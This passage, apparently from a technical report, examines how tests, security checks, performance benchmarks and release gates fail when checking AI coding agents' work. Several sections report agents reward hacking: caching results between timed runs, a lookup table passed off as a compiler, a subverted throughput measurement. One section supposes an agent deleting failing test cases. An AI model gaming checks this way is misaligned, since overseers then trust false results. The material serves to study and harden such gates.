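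The patches came from runs that the research group Epoch AI did before upgrading its agent software in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". No one seems to have repeated the maintainer study with newer models. The closest evidence is SWE-Proof's audit, which found that 31.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. The audit ignored style, so at least the functional part of the gap had not disappeared.

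### What coverage and mutation testing measure

No team can ask four maintainers about every patch, so many use a number to judge whether their tests are thorough enough. Suppose the swimming pool's refund rule looks like this:

```
refund = 0
if hours_ahead >= 24:
    refund = 12
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. A single test that cancels 25 hours ahead runs all three lines, so statement coverage is already 100%. Branch coverage also requires each condition to be true at least once and false at least once, which takes a second test, such as one that cancels 23 hours ahead.

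In mutation testing, a mutant is a copy of the program with one small change. The tests kill a mutant if at least one gives a different result on it than on the original. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that could be killed, which excludes mutants that behave the same as the original. One mutant here replaces ">=" with ">", and only a test at exactly 24 hours kills it.

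| Hours ahead in the tests | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Mutant with ">" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 50% | Survives |
| 25 and 23 | 100% | 100% | Survives |
| 25, 23 and 24 | 100% | 100% | Killed |

Coverage therefore measures which code ran, and mutation testing measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in that code. Both start from the existing code, so neither reveals a mistake that the code and its tests share, such as the 10-euro refund. Coverage also gives full credit to a test that runs the code but ignores the result.

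### Triggering a fault without detecting it

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how much these scores reveal when models write both the code and the tests. They distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program gives a different result from a correct one on the test's input. It detects the fault only if the faulty result also differs from the result the test expects.

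Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 short Python programs, half of them from task descriptions with deliberate flaws such as missing details. The researchers compared the programs with reference solutions and found 73,785 faulty ones, most of them easy to catch. They discarded every fault that at least a quarter of their tests triggered, then kept the hardest to catch of the rest for each model and task, which left 6,066.

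A model also wrote a large pool of tests. For each fault, the researchers drew tests at random and kept those that raised the score on one criterion, until the selection scored as well as the whole pool. They did this 100 times for each criterion. On average, tests selected by statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those selected by branch coverage triggered 38.9%, and those selected by mutation testing triggered 32.2%, but the selected tests detected only 1% to 2% of the faults.

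Most of the triggered faults went undetected because the tests expected the wrong answer. The model could see the faulty code when it wrote the tests, and earlier experiments had found that models in that position tend to write tests that treat the code's behavior as correct.

Hamidi and colleagues tried to fix this by having a model write the expected results from the task description alone, without seeing the code. They kept the inputs from the tests that had triggered a fault. For the tests selected by mutation score, average detection rose from about 2% to 8%. The best result came from GPT-5-mini on programs that use many libraries, where detection rose from 1% to 28.6%. These rates are out of all faults, including those that no selected test had triggered. In the best case, the tests had triggered 77% of the faults, so the new expected results exposed roughly 37% of the faults they could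 have exposed.

It's hard to explain why detection didn't change at all for the tests selected by statement or branch coverage. The researchers say it's because only the expected results changed, but that would explain why triggering stayed the same, not why detection did.

The programs were short, the models were small or old, and the selection favoured faults that are hard to catch, so ordinary tests should do better than 1% to 2%. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to accept an agent's tests just because they reach 90% coverage. Carlini's compiler tests were strong because GCC supplied the right answers, which a coverage score cannot do.

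### Working code that is insecure

Functional tests check that a program does what it should, so they can miss security flaws, which mostly involve the program allowing things it should block. For example, a page that shows customers their own bookings can pass every functional test and still show those bookings to anyone else who requests them.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task asks for a feature without mentioning security, and hidden tests check function and security separately. Six recent models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, produced working code for 89.1% of the tasks and code that was also secure for 24.7%, so about 72% of its working programs failed the security tests. Every task is based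 on code where someone had already made a security mistake, so the share of working code that is insecure is probably much lower in everyday programming.

The researchers then added one sentence asking for secure code and repeated the tasks with four of the models. For three of them, the share of code that both worked and was secure rose by 15 to 21 points, while the share that worked changed little. The fourth gained only one point. Even with the reminder, most of the code was insecure.

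Models did best on checks tied to the line being written, such as whether a value fits in the memory allocated for it. They almost never handled weaknesses that must be fixed with a policy missing from the specification, such as which data a reply may reveal.

The models also tended to fail on the same tasks. If their successes had been unrelated, at least one of the six would have written a secure program for about 76% of the tasks, but the actual figure was 44%. A second model can still help, because the best single model wrote secure programs for only 25.1% of the tasks.

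### Silent failures in seven frameworks

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked at how such code gets through agent pipelines. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all using the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable results. Each result went through four levels of checks:

1. The code has valid syntax.
2. It passes the available functional checks, including tests.
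3. A security scanner finds no serious problem.
4. A score based on risky patterns, such as outside input reaching a dangerous command, stays below a threshold.

A silent failure passes the first two levels, fails the third or fourth, and is confirmed on inspection as a real weakness. The last two levels flagged 252 results that had passed the first two. People confirmed 170 of these and dismissed the other 82, about a third, as false alarms. The confirmed cases make up 16.5% of all results and at least that share of the results that passed the functional checks. The true number may be larger, since nobody inspected code that neither security check had flagged.

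In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, often tidying the code around a dangerous call but keeping the call. In 52, it introduced a new weakness, frequently in configuration files that nobody had asked for. In the other 36, it added a defence that an attacker could get around. These 36 had the highest average risk score and could easily mislead a reviewer who only checks that a defence is present.

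Several of the frameworks include an AI reviewer, but it rarely flagged the weakness in the confirmed cases. This doesn't give a miss rate, because the study counts only weaknesses that reached the final code and so excludes any that a reviewer caught and the agent repaired. Bai and colleagues also found that 107 of the 170 failures came from 26 tasks on which at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness. The frameworks' shared model may explain this, but the tasks may also have made the mistake more likely.

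### When tests made the code less secure

*When Talk Isn't Code* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how letting models run tests affects the security of their code. The researchers had 15 models write programs that handle network traffic, then attacked the programs in a sandbox. Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it had one attempt and couldn't run its code. In the second, it could run a small set of functional tests and had up to three rounds of repair. The third added a full security specification.

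The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in two of the four tasks: forwarding web requests and reassembling messages that arrive in pieces.

| Condition | Forwarding: MiniMax-2.5 | Forwarding: median model | Reassembly: Kimi-2.6 | Reassembly: median model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 25% | 0% | At most 9% | 2% |
| Functional tests | 42% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Tests and security specification | 25% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

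For the median model, tests did no harm in these tasks. Successful attacks rose from three in 12 to five for MiniMax-2.5, which could easily be chance. The rise for Kimi-2.6 is too large to be chance, but it comes from three programs. All three passed every functional test, but none checked whether the pieces of a message overlapped, although the instructions listed this rule.

Li and colleagues suggest that an agent can create weaknesses while repairing its code to pass functional tests. That is plausible, but every program passed the first time the researchers' software ran the tests, so any such repair must have happened earlier, while the agent was testing its own work.

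Researchers asked 14 models which protections a program for looking up internet addresses needs, and 13 named a well-known check. The original security specification didn't require that check, and none of the 42 programs that the models wrote from the specification included it. After the researchers added a paragraph requiring the check, the success rate of the attack that it guards against fell from 100% to 34%. A separate weakness that the paragraph didn't mention stayed as common as before. Teams should therefore write security requirements into the specification even if the model can name them when asked.

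### Security tests with wrong verdicts

Security tests added to the gate to catch these failures can also be wrong. The experts who worked with Wu and colleagues found that many existing security tests searched the source text instead of observing what the program did. Code could sometimes pass just by including a suitable comment, so the experts rewrote the tests.

In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared security tests that people had written for real fixes with tests that an AI agent wrote for the same vulnerabilities. They ran both sets on 2,450 solutions by coding agents that had passed their functional tests, and judged 1,815 of the solutions (74%) to be vulnerable.

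| | Human-written tests | AI-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Secure solutions rejected, of 635 | 106 (16.7%) | 18 (2.8%) |
| Vulnerable solutions accepted, of 1,815 | 30 (1.7%) | 25 (1.4%) |

Most of the false rejections by human-written tests occurred because the tests required a detail of the original fix when other fixes would have been just as safe. For example, a website can stop an unauthorised visitor by showing an error or by redirecting them to the login page, but a test that requires the error rejects the redirect. For 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the human-written tests rejected every secure solution. An agent facing such a gate would have to keep rewriting good code until it happened to match the original fix. The AI agent had instructions to test whether the attack had any effect, wherever the defence was, and people could write their tests that way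 too.

The low miss rates are less certain. The two sets of tests gave the same verdict on 2,271 solutions, and the researchers treated those verdicts as correct. They investigated only the 179 disagreements, by running an attack against each solution. Any wrong verdict that both sets gave therefore counts as correct. Of the 2,271 solutions, 511 passed both sets. If 5% of those were vulnerable, misses would rise from 30 to 56 for the human-written tests and from 25 to 51 for the AI-written ones.

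Even so, either set would make a valuable gate. Without security tests, 74% of the working solutions let through would be vulnerable. If the shared verdicts are right, that figure would fall to about 5% with the human-written tests and about 4% with the AI-written ones. But Wang and colleagues could build these tests only because someone had already found and fixed each vulnerability. The pool's new cancellation feature has no such history, so someone would first have to work out what an attacker might try.

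## Performance benchmarks as gates

Code can pass every functional test and still be far too slow, as some programs compiled with Carlini's compiler were. Catching this requires a performance gate, which is harder to build than a functional test because a program's running time varies slightly from run to run. The gate has to separate real slowdowns from this noise.

### From baseline to verdict

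A typical gate first times the current version of the program, called the baseline, and then times the new version on the same workload. It repeats both measurements, averages them and calculates how much slower the new version is. If the slowdown exceeds a threshold, such as 5%, the gate blocks the change.

Suppose a change has no effect on speed. Assume that running times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3%, and that each run is independent of the others. With n runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

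s = 3% × √(2 ÷ n).

With one run of each version, s is 4.24%. The 5% threshold is then 1.18 standard deviations above zero, and the unchanged program fails 11.9% of the time. For a project with 20 such benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.119)²⁰, or about 92%. With ten runs of each version, s falls to 1.34% and the threshold is 3.73 standard deviations above zero. One benchmark then fails about 0.01% of the time, and the chance of any false alarm among the 20 is about 0.2%.

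False alarms are a particular problem when an agent handles them, because the agent will edit code that was never slow. If the gate then measures both versions again, that benchmark has an 88% chance of passing whatever the agent did, and a pass will make the edit seem to have worked.

More runs also help the gate catch real slowdowns, unless they are close to the threshold.

| True slowdown | Blocked, one run each | Blocked, ten runs each |
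|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 0.01% |
| 3% | 32% | 7% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 8% | 76% | 99% |

If a gate fails changes that are more than 5% slower, a change that is exactly 5% slower fails half the time, no matter how many runs the gate averages. *AdapBench* (2026), which replays recorded benchmarks with a 3% boundary, labels such cases "borderline" because their verdicts flip from one replay to the next. A gate could treat them as undecided and send them to a person.

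Small slowdowns can also add up. If ten changes each make the program 3% slower, it ends up 34% slower, and even with ten runs of each version, the chance that all ten changes pass is about 50%. Comparing each new version with the last release as well would catch this.

### Noise that averaging doesn't remove

In practice, noise is often correlated across benchmarks. If another job slows the machine while the gate is timing the new version, all 20 benchmarks may fail together, which looks like much stronger evidence of a regression than a single failure. Alternating between the old and new versions reduces this risk because a slowdown then affects both.

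Some errors are the same on every run, so averaging doesn't remove them. *How to benchmark* (2026) describes two implementations that should have been equally fast but differed by perhaps 10% because of code alignment, meaning where their instructions happened to sit in memory. Building 16 copies of the program, with irrelevant constants added to shift the code, confirmed the cause. In the example above, a false 10% slowdown of this kind would fail the gate 88% of the time with one run of each version and almost always with ten.

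Projects therefore combine several precautions. *Detecting Performance-Relevant Changes in Configurable Software Systems* (2025) flags a revision if even one configuration of the program slows down, which makes false alarms more likely. To limit them, it counts only substantial slowdowns and measures everything ten times on identical hardware. According to *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026), engineers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sometimes rerun performance tests several times to get stable results, and people confirm the regressions.

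### Replaying 740 known improvements

The benchmarks GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency test how well agents can speed up real open-source projects. Each task measures the agent's patch against a reference patch, an optimisation made by human developers. Since the reference patches are known to be good, they should pass on any ordinary machine.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, replayed all 740 reference patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, three times on each. The machines had the same amount of memory and the same number of virtual processors, but their chips came from both Intel and AMD and from different generations. A patch counted as valid only if it met its benchmark's own rule in all 12 replays:

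- GSO requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast as before, or 1.1 times for some tasks with few tests.
- SWE-Perf repeats each test 20 times and requires statistical support for a gain of more than 5%.
- SWE-fficiency requires the time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the new running time.

| Benchmark | Reference patches | Faster in all 12 replays | Valid in all 12 replays | Median change in running time | Median variation between replays |
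|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% | 3.81 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.41 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% | 2.41 points |

SWE-Perf did worst even though its timings varied least, because its patches hardly changed the measured time. It times the projects' existing unit tests, which may barely use the optimised code, while the other two benchmarks use workloads designed to measure performance. SWE-Perf also counts only gains that its statistical test supports, so the true gains may be larger.

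The typical GSO patch saves about as much time as the typical SWE-fficiency patch, so the difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from their rules. GSO can disqualify a patch if one test runs only 1.19 times as fast in one replay, while SWE-fficiency requires only a saving that is distinguishable from noise.

Requiring 12 passes is also strict. A patch with an independent 95% chance of meeting its rule in each replay would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their count may leave out usable tasks. A gate normally needs only one pass-or-fail result, but a change near the threshold could still pass on one machine and fail on another.

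### How scoring changes the ranking

GSO's score is the share of tasks on which the agent's patch is correct and roughly matches the reference speedup. SWE-fficiency instead divides the agent's speedup by the reference speedup to get a ratio r for each task, then takes the harmonic mean over all N tasks:

score = N ÷ Σ (1 ÷ max(r, 0.001)).

If an agent matched the reference on 497 of 498 tasks and had a ratio of 0.001 on the last, it would score 99.8% under GSO's rule. Its harmonic mean would be 498 ÷ (497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

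An incorrect patch counts as no speedup, so its ratio is 1 divided by the expert's reference speedup. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent therefore loses far more by failing a task where the expert achieved a very large speedup than by failing one where the speedup was modest.

Eight models appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, all running in the same agent software. The two official rankings differ on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models, and GPT-5 is seventh on GSO but second on SWE-fficiency. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's scoring rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the number of pairs ordered differently fell to six, so the scoring rule explains only part of the difference.

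Each model's ten worst tasks on SWE-fficiency make up 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score. Raising the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5 changed the rank of six of the eight models, moving Claude Opus 4.5 from first to third.

A gate sometimes should penalize one terrible result heavily. If a swimming pool's booking page takes a minute to load, slightly faster pages elsewhere don't make up for it. A separate limit for each page catches the slow one more transparently than a harmonic mean across pages.

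### Why very short tests can't rank programs

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, wanted to train models to write fast code by rewarding speed, so they needed to rank programs by running time. The programming-contest tests they started with took only 0.088 seconds on average. They modelled each measurement as

observed time = true time × (1 + proportional noise) + additive noise.

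The additive part comes from causes such as scheduling delays and doesn't shrink when the test is short. A 50-millisecond delay adds 57% to a 0.088-second test but less than 2% to a three-second test.

The team simulated pairs of programs in which one was about 20% slower than the other. In the first setting, each pair ran 35 tests that typically took a tenth of a second, so the slower program took only about 20 milliseconds longer per test. With additive noise of around 100 milliseconds, a rule based on a time limit for every test identified the faster program only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Choosing the best limit afterwards did not make the rule reliable. Counting which program was faster on more of the tests worked better because some of the errors cancelled out. In the second setting, with 122 tests that typically took nearly three seconds, both methods tolerated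 much more noise.

The noise levels in the simulation are assumptions, but the team also saw the problem in practice. They timed unchanged code repeatedly on machines that were also training the model, and its rank among human-written programs moved by 41 percentage points on average. In response, they created tests with larger inputs and timed programs on separate, isolated machines.

A single load of the pool's booking calendar takes 80 milliseconds, so it is also a very short test. The pool's gate therefore loads the calendar a thousand times, but repetition creates a new problem when the code comes from an agent that is trying to pass.

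### Saving the answer after the first run

When a benchmark loads the same calendar 1,000 times, an agent can make the program save the calendar after the first load and return the saved copy the other 999 times. Deng and colleagues found many patches like this on SWE-fficiency-Lite, a 100-task sample of SWE-fficiency. The benchmark times each workload repeatedly within one process.

The researchers tested an agent that received only timings as feedback. It reached at least 95% of the reference speedup on 62% of tasks, but a detector classed 18 of its successful patches as reward hacking. Of these, 14 stored results or kept other state between runs. The researchers then ran the agent again, timing only the first run of each workload. The number of hacks fell from 18 to 3, which accounts for most of the drop in the raw score from 62% to 49%. The score excluding hacks rose slightly, from 44%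 to 46%.

Timing only the first run loses the benefit of averaging, though the added variation was under 3% on average. A gate could avoid the trade-off by starting a fresh process for each of its ten runs and timing the first request in each, as long as no saved results remain on disk.

Another patch sped up the printing of large arrays by formatting only the first and last rows. The correctness tests missed the shortcut because it applied only to very large arrays, like those in the timed workload. The obvious defence is to check the output of the timed runs.

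A gate should also reject impossible results. *InferenceBench* (2026) reports a run in which a language-model server being tuned by an agent appeared to produce 118 million tokens per second. The agent had subverted the measurement. The run still passed the quality check, with 122 correct answers out of 500 against a required minimum of 121.6.

Shetty and Jain (2025), writing for the GSO team, used GPT-5 to look for such tricks in attempts by the leading models of the time. They found that 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. GSO's requirement of 95% of the expert's speedup filtered out many of these hacks, because crude tricks rarely made the program fast enough. A gate that only forbids slowdowns would filter out fewer of them.

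### When fitting the workload is good engineering

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software on speeding up 12 slow C programs. Some early results looked suspiciously good, including one program that apparently ran 493 times as fast. The team audited these results and found seven cases of shortcuts.

In one case, the agent left the final validation code alone but studied how the validator used the program, found patterns in the validator's requests, and rewrote the program to fit them. One rule that the team wrote for later runs suggests what such a shortcut can look like. It requires a dictionary to return values that the program actually stored, rather than calculate them from the keys. After the audit, Cui and colleagues discarded one of the seven results and repeated the other six tasks under stricter instructions. The verified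 speedups then ranged from 1.0 to 13.1 times.

Yet developers often record how people use a program and then optimise it for that use. If nearly all of the pool's customers look at the next two weeks of the calendar, it makes sense to store those weeks so that they load quickly. Cui and colleagues propose replacing the benchmark's data with equivalent data and checking whether the gain survives. With different bookings, the two-week calendar would still load quickly, while a program that had memorised the test's bookings would lose its speed gain.

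Someone still has to decide what counts as equivalent. Testing with bookings a year ahead would make the two-week design look slow, and whether that test is fair depends on how customers use the site. In the audit, a single expert reviewed the suspicious cases. The team also ran each combination only once per task, so the seven cases don't show how often agents take shortcuts.

### Workloads the agent never sees

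Held-out workloads apply the same idea automatically. Deng and colleagues' full system reached the reference level on 44% of GSO tasks but 75% of SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks, and they cite as the reason that GSO has held-out workloads while SWE-fficiency doesn't. This is probably only part of the reason, because GSO's tasks also more often require changes to low-level code.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar difference with functional tests. Agents built 30 systems, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, using visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Held-out tests then tested the features in combination. The benchmark's reward hacking gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

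In the most extreme case, an agent meant to write a C compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search program running the agent kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed in combination, which is a defect rather than cheating.

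An earlier paper by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, compared public and private scores on optimisation tasks, and Zhao and colleagues reprint the comparison in an appendix to *SpecBench*. It covers 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench, where agents speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The public score is the kernel's speed in isolation, and the private score is the speed of training a whole model with it. Another ten tasks come from ALE-Bench, which covers problems such as scheduling and packing. For these, the public score uses a few test cases and the private score uses the full hidden set.

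The paper uses two measures:

- The hacking rate is the percentage of optimisations that improve the public score but not the private one.
- The hacking gap is the public improvement minus the private improvement, each relative to its baseline. If a kernel becomes 1.8 times as fast but training speed stays the same, the gap is 0.8.

Across all runs, the hacking rate was 73.8% on Kernel-Bench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. In the standard setup, the three models' average gaps ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on Kernel-Bench and from 0.83 to 2.24 on ALE-Bench, though the ALE-Bench margins of error were very wide. On Kernel-Bench, the difference between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain grew with longer searches, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

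These rates overstate cheating, because the definition ignores how the agent achieved the public gain. Suppose a kernel takes up 5% of training time and an agent honestly makes it twice as fast. Training time falls by 2.5%, which noise of 3% could hide. The study would then count the improvement as hacking. The rates are better read as the share of all optimisations that produced a public gain but no private one.

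### Asking the agent to look back

The team also tried an intervention called retrospection, in which the model reviewed the history of its own search and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. Any warning went into later prompts. Reviews happened at random after a given share of steps or whenever the public score reached a new best.

| When the model looked back | Hacking rate, Kernel-Bench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
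|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The gain from reviews after 15% of steps may not be repeatable, since there is no clear reason they would help when reviews after 10% or 20% don't. Reviewing each new best score lowered the rate by 19 points on Kernel-Bench but raised it by 21 on ALE-Bench. The paper doesn't report how retrospection affected the hacking gap.

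A separate judge may be more reliable than an agent reviewing itself. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on. A model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and held-out tests added very little. But a judge looking for cheating has no reason to flag an honest optimisation that works only on the visible workload. A held-out workload is needed to show that the program is no faster in use.

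## A release gate that passed without running its checks

A gate can also pass a build because its checks never ran. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a blocking gate in a release pipeline that reported a pass after 48 seconds. One part of the gate had run neither of its two checks, and another had run only six of its eight. Builds kept passing for about two weeks.

The software stores sensor readings from an industrial process, and detectors search the readings for particular conditions. The gate runs the detectors on stored data and compares their output with the expected results. Its two false-positive checks confirm that a detector reports nothing when the condition it looks for is absent.

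In the recorded run, nobody had set up one of the databases in the test environment. Every case that read from it stopped with an error, and the gate recorded those cases as unavailable. The only outward sign of trouble was that the run was short, because much of the work never happened. This was easy to miss because most teams welcome a faster build.

### How an empty run passes

The gate first dropped every case without a result and then applied two rules. In simplified form, they were:

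```
ran = cases that produced a result

# Rule 1
violations = number of cases in ran with a wrong result
if violations == 0: pass

# Rule 2
answer = True if every case in ran is consistent,
         False if any is not,
         None if ran is empty
if answer != False: pass
```

If no case produces a result, rule 1 counts zero violations among zero cases and passes. Rule 2 also passes, because its combined answer is None ("no answer"), which is not equal to False. Logicians call a claim about every member of an empty set vacuously true, and under both rules such a claim counted as evidence that the software worked.

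The consistency checks failed slightly differently. Six of the eight ran, so their combined result was presumably True, but the other two had dropped off the list. If rule 2 required True, the gate would block an empty run but still pass this one. The table shows how each rule handles eight cases.

| What happened | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 2, requiring True | Also requiring eight results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
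| Eight ran, all correct | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Eight ran, one wrong | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Six ran, all correct | Pass | Pass | Pass | Block |
| None ran | Pass | Pass | Block | Block |

Jeon traces the false pass through five layers:

1. The pipeline waited for one database to be ready but had no such step for the other, which answered "not found".
2. The step that loads the test data caught the error, printed a warning and continued.
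3. Each affected case recorded an empty result and marked itself unavailable.
4. The gate counted violations only among the remaining cases and never compared their number with the number of cases defined.
5. The second rule treated "no answer" as "no inconsistency".

Most of these choices are easy to defend on their own. Continuing after a warning, for example, helps a developer whose laptop has no database. But by the fourth step the gate had discarded the evidence that anything was wrong, and no later step could recover it.

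### A third verdict

Jeon added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the build as a violation does. The gate now compares the number of cases that ran with the number it expected, and prints both. The expected number is calculated from the case definitions, so adding a ninth case raises it to nine. The second rule now passes only if the answer is True. The strict behaviour turns on automatically in the shared build system and stays off on developers' machines, where a missing database is normal.

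The next build failed with the same result, six of eight cases, that had been passing for two weeks. It passed again only after the team fixed the environment and all eight cases ran.

Jeon also moved the decision rule into a separate function that needs no database, which made it easy to test. Six of the 11 new regression tests failed on the old code, all because it passed a run in which no case had produced a result. Running the new tests on the old code was useful because a test that passes on both versions does not show whether the repair worked. Jeon advises testing every gate with an input whose cases all fail to run. Developers rarely think of this because they usually test gates with cases that produce results.

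If agents can edit the cases, one could delete the two that won't run, which would lower the expected count to six and let the build pass. Locking the case definitions, as some pipelines lock their test files, would prevent this.

A pipeline should also route the third verdict differently from a violation. A violation should go back to the coding agent. When a check can't run because a database is down, the result gives no information about the code, and an agent told only that the build failed may start rewriting code that works. The pipeline should instead restart the database or call a person. SWE-Proof's "inapplicable" differs from both verdicts because it marks a check that correctly had nothing to examine.

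A third verdict has a precedent in a standard from ETSI (2021), the European telecommunications standards body. The standard defines a language for writing tests in which a verdict can be "none" or "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. In one of its examples, a component that dies before giving any verdict counts as a failure, and one that dies after giving a verdict counts as inconclusive and needs further analysis.

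AI reviewers need the same option. Under the instructions for an AI verifier in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a check that didn't run proves nothing, and the verifier must report "unverified" and explain why if it can't run the decisive check.

### Skipped jobs that count as successes

The testing tool pytest has a separate exit code for a run that finds no tests, according to pytest's *Exit codes*. This catches an empty run but not one that finds only six of eight tests.

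On GitHub, a project can require certain jobs to succeed before anyone merges a pull request. But GitHub's *Status checks* warns that a skipped job reports "Success" and doesn't prevent a merge, even if it is required. Suppose the swimming pool's pipeline has one job that starts a test database and another that runs the refund tests on it, and only the second is required. If the database job fails, GitHub skips the refund tests and may allow the merge. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* describes a setting that makes the required job run even when an earlier job has failed.

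According to the same page, if GitHub instead skips a whole workflow because the change doesn't touch certain files, the required checks stay "pending" and block the merge. A team that has seen this happen could easily assume that the other kind of skip blocks a merge too.

CircleCI, which also runs automated builds, had planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes, but in 2025 it decided not to report them at all. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* explains that this prevents a skipped job from bypassing a required check. Not reporting skipped jobs is the safer default, though it can block a change that didn't need the skipped job.

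### What the repaired gate still missed

The repaired gate blocks a build if a detector doesn't run, but if a detector runs and misses what it should detect, the gate only prints the result. Separate work later showed that one detector was firing by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points, and only because of a rounding artifact in unrelated data. If it had stopped firing, the build would still have passed with six working detectors instead of seven.

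The false-positive checks wouldn't help, because a detector that never fires passes them. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu et al., 2026) deals with this problem in a benchmark where models write the software that runs a coding agent. In one test, the software is told to read a link to a file outside its permitted folder. The test passes if the file's contents don't appear in what the software sends to the model, so software that can't read any files would also pass.

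They therefore add positive controls, companion tests in which something must happen. Here, the software must also read a link to a file inside the folder. If it can't, the first test counts as failed regardless of its own result. Of the benchmark's 328 tests, 130 have at least one positive control. Jeon's gate could likewise accept a detector's negative result only if the same detector fires on data that contains the condition.

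A check can also run in full on the wrong data. *Empty Intersection* (Jeon, 2026), a companion paper, examines two checks in the same system that decide whether a repair to the industrial process has worked. Both checks passed, but one relied on 24 values that the system itself had generated, and the other read none of the 45 new rows it was meant to examine. It sorted the table by date and read the latest eight rows, but nearly 70,000 rows had later dates than the new ones.

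When Jeon changed the two checks to accept only observed values and added a third verdict, "undetermined", both returned that verdict instead of "pass". This result was inevitable because a generator produced every value in this development system. The 45 unread rows are better evidence of a fault. A count of completed checks would have included the check that left those rows unread, so a gate may also need to report which data each check read.

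### Broken backups and a leaked word list

Jeon describes eight other cases in which someone treated a description of a system as proof of its state. In one, Jeon saved copies of the databases and confirmed that each file existed, had a plausible size, began correctly and matched its recorded hash, a fingerprint of its contents. None of the files would load, as the first attempt to restore them into an empty database showed within seconds.

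Jeon made another of the errors while anonymising the paper's own files. A check searched each new commit for identifying words, using a list that included terms from the company's industry. Jeon realised that the list was itself a clue and removed it in the next commit, but the earlier commit, already on a remote server, still contained it. The check couldn't catch this because it searched only what was about to be committed. Jeon found the list by searching the whole history, then deleted the remote repository and created a new one.

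The same checker had the original gate's fault. If the only changed file was one it skipped, it reported zero violations in zero files as a pass. Jeon had read the checker's code several times without noticing the fault, and found it only by running the checker. Later it turned out that the hook meant to start the checker before every commit had never run in that copy of the repository. The hook's file was there, but nobody had applied the setting that tells Git where to find it, so the checker had run only when Jeon started it by hand.

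Jeon counts 11 errors of this kind in the project, most of them in tools built to prevent such errors, so knowing about the problem evidently did little to prevent it. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) reports a similar problem in a program that verifies evidence files, where 75 of the 112 statements that reject bad input could be deleted without any test failing.

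### How much the case proves

Anyone can follow the two rules and see that they pass an empty run, but how often gates fail this way is unknown. Jeon selected the nine cases for their shared pattern and didn't record how many systems were sound, so the cases give no failure rate. Two of them come from public projects, but Jeon found both while looking for the pattern and also submitted the fixes.

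Readers can't inspect the main system either, because Jeon removed its name and identifying details. They can check the published measurements only against a snapshot that Jeon prepared. Jeon also didn't list all the gate's rules, so readers can't tell whether any others had the same fault.

Jeon argues that the errors follow a pattern, since all nine made a system look better supported by evidence than it was, and random errors would go both ways. The way the nine cases were selected weakens this argument. Errors in the other direction also happen, as the false rejections by Zhou's reviewer showed, but people notice them quickly because they block somebody's work. False passes probably last longer, but nine selected cases can't show that they are more common.

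Jeon claims, more practically, that a single query, command or comparison would have caught seven of the nine errors. That is true in hindsight, once someone knows what to check. A count of expected results is useful because it builds one of those checks into every run, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

### An audit that stopped unnoticed

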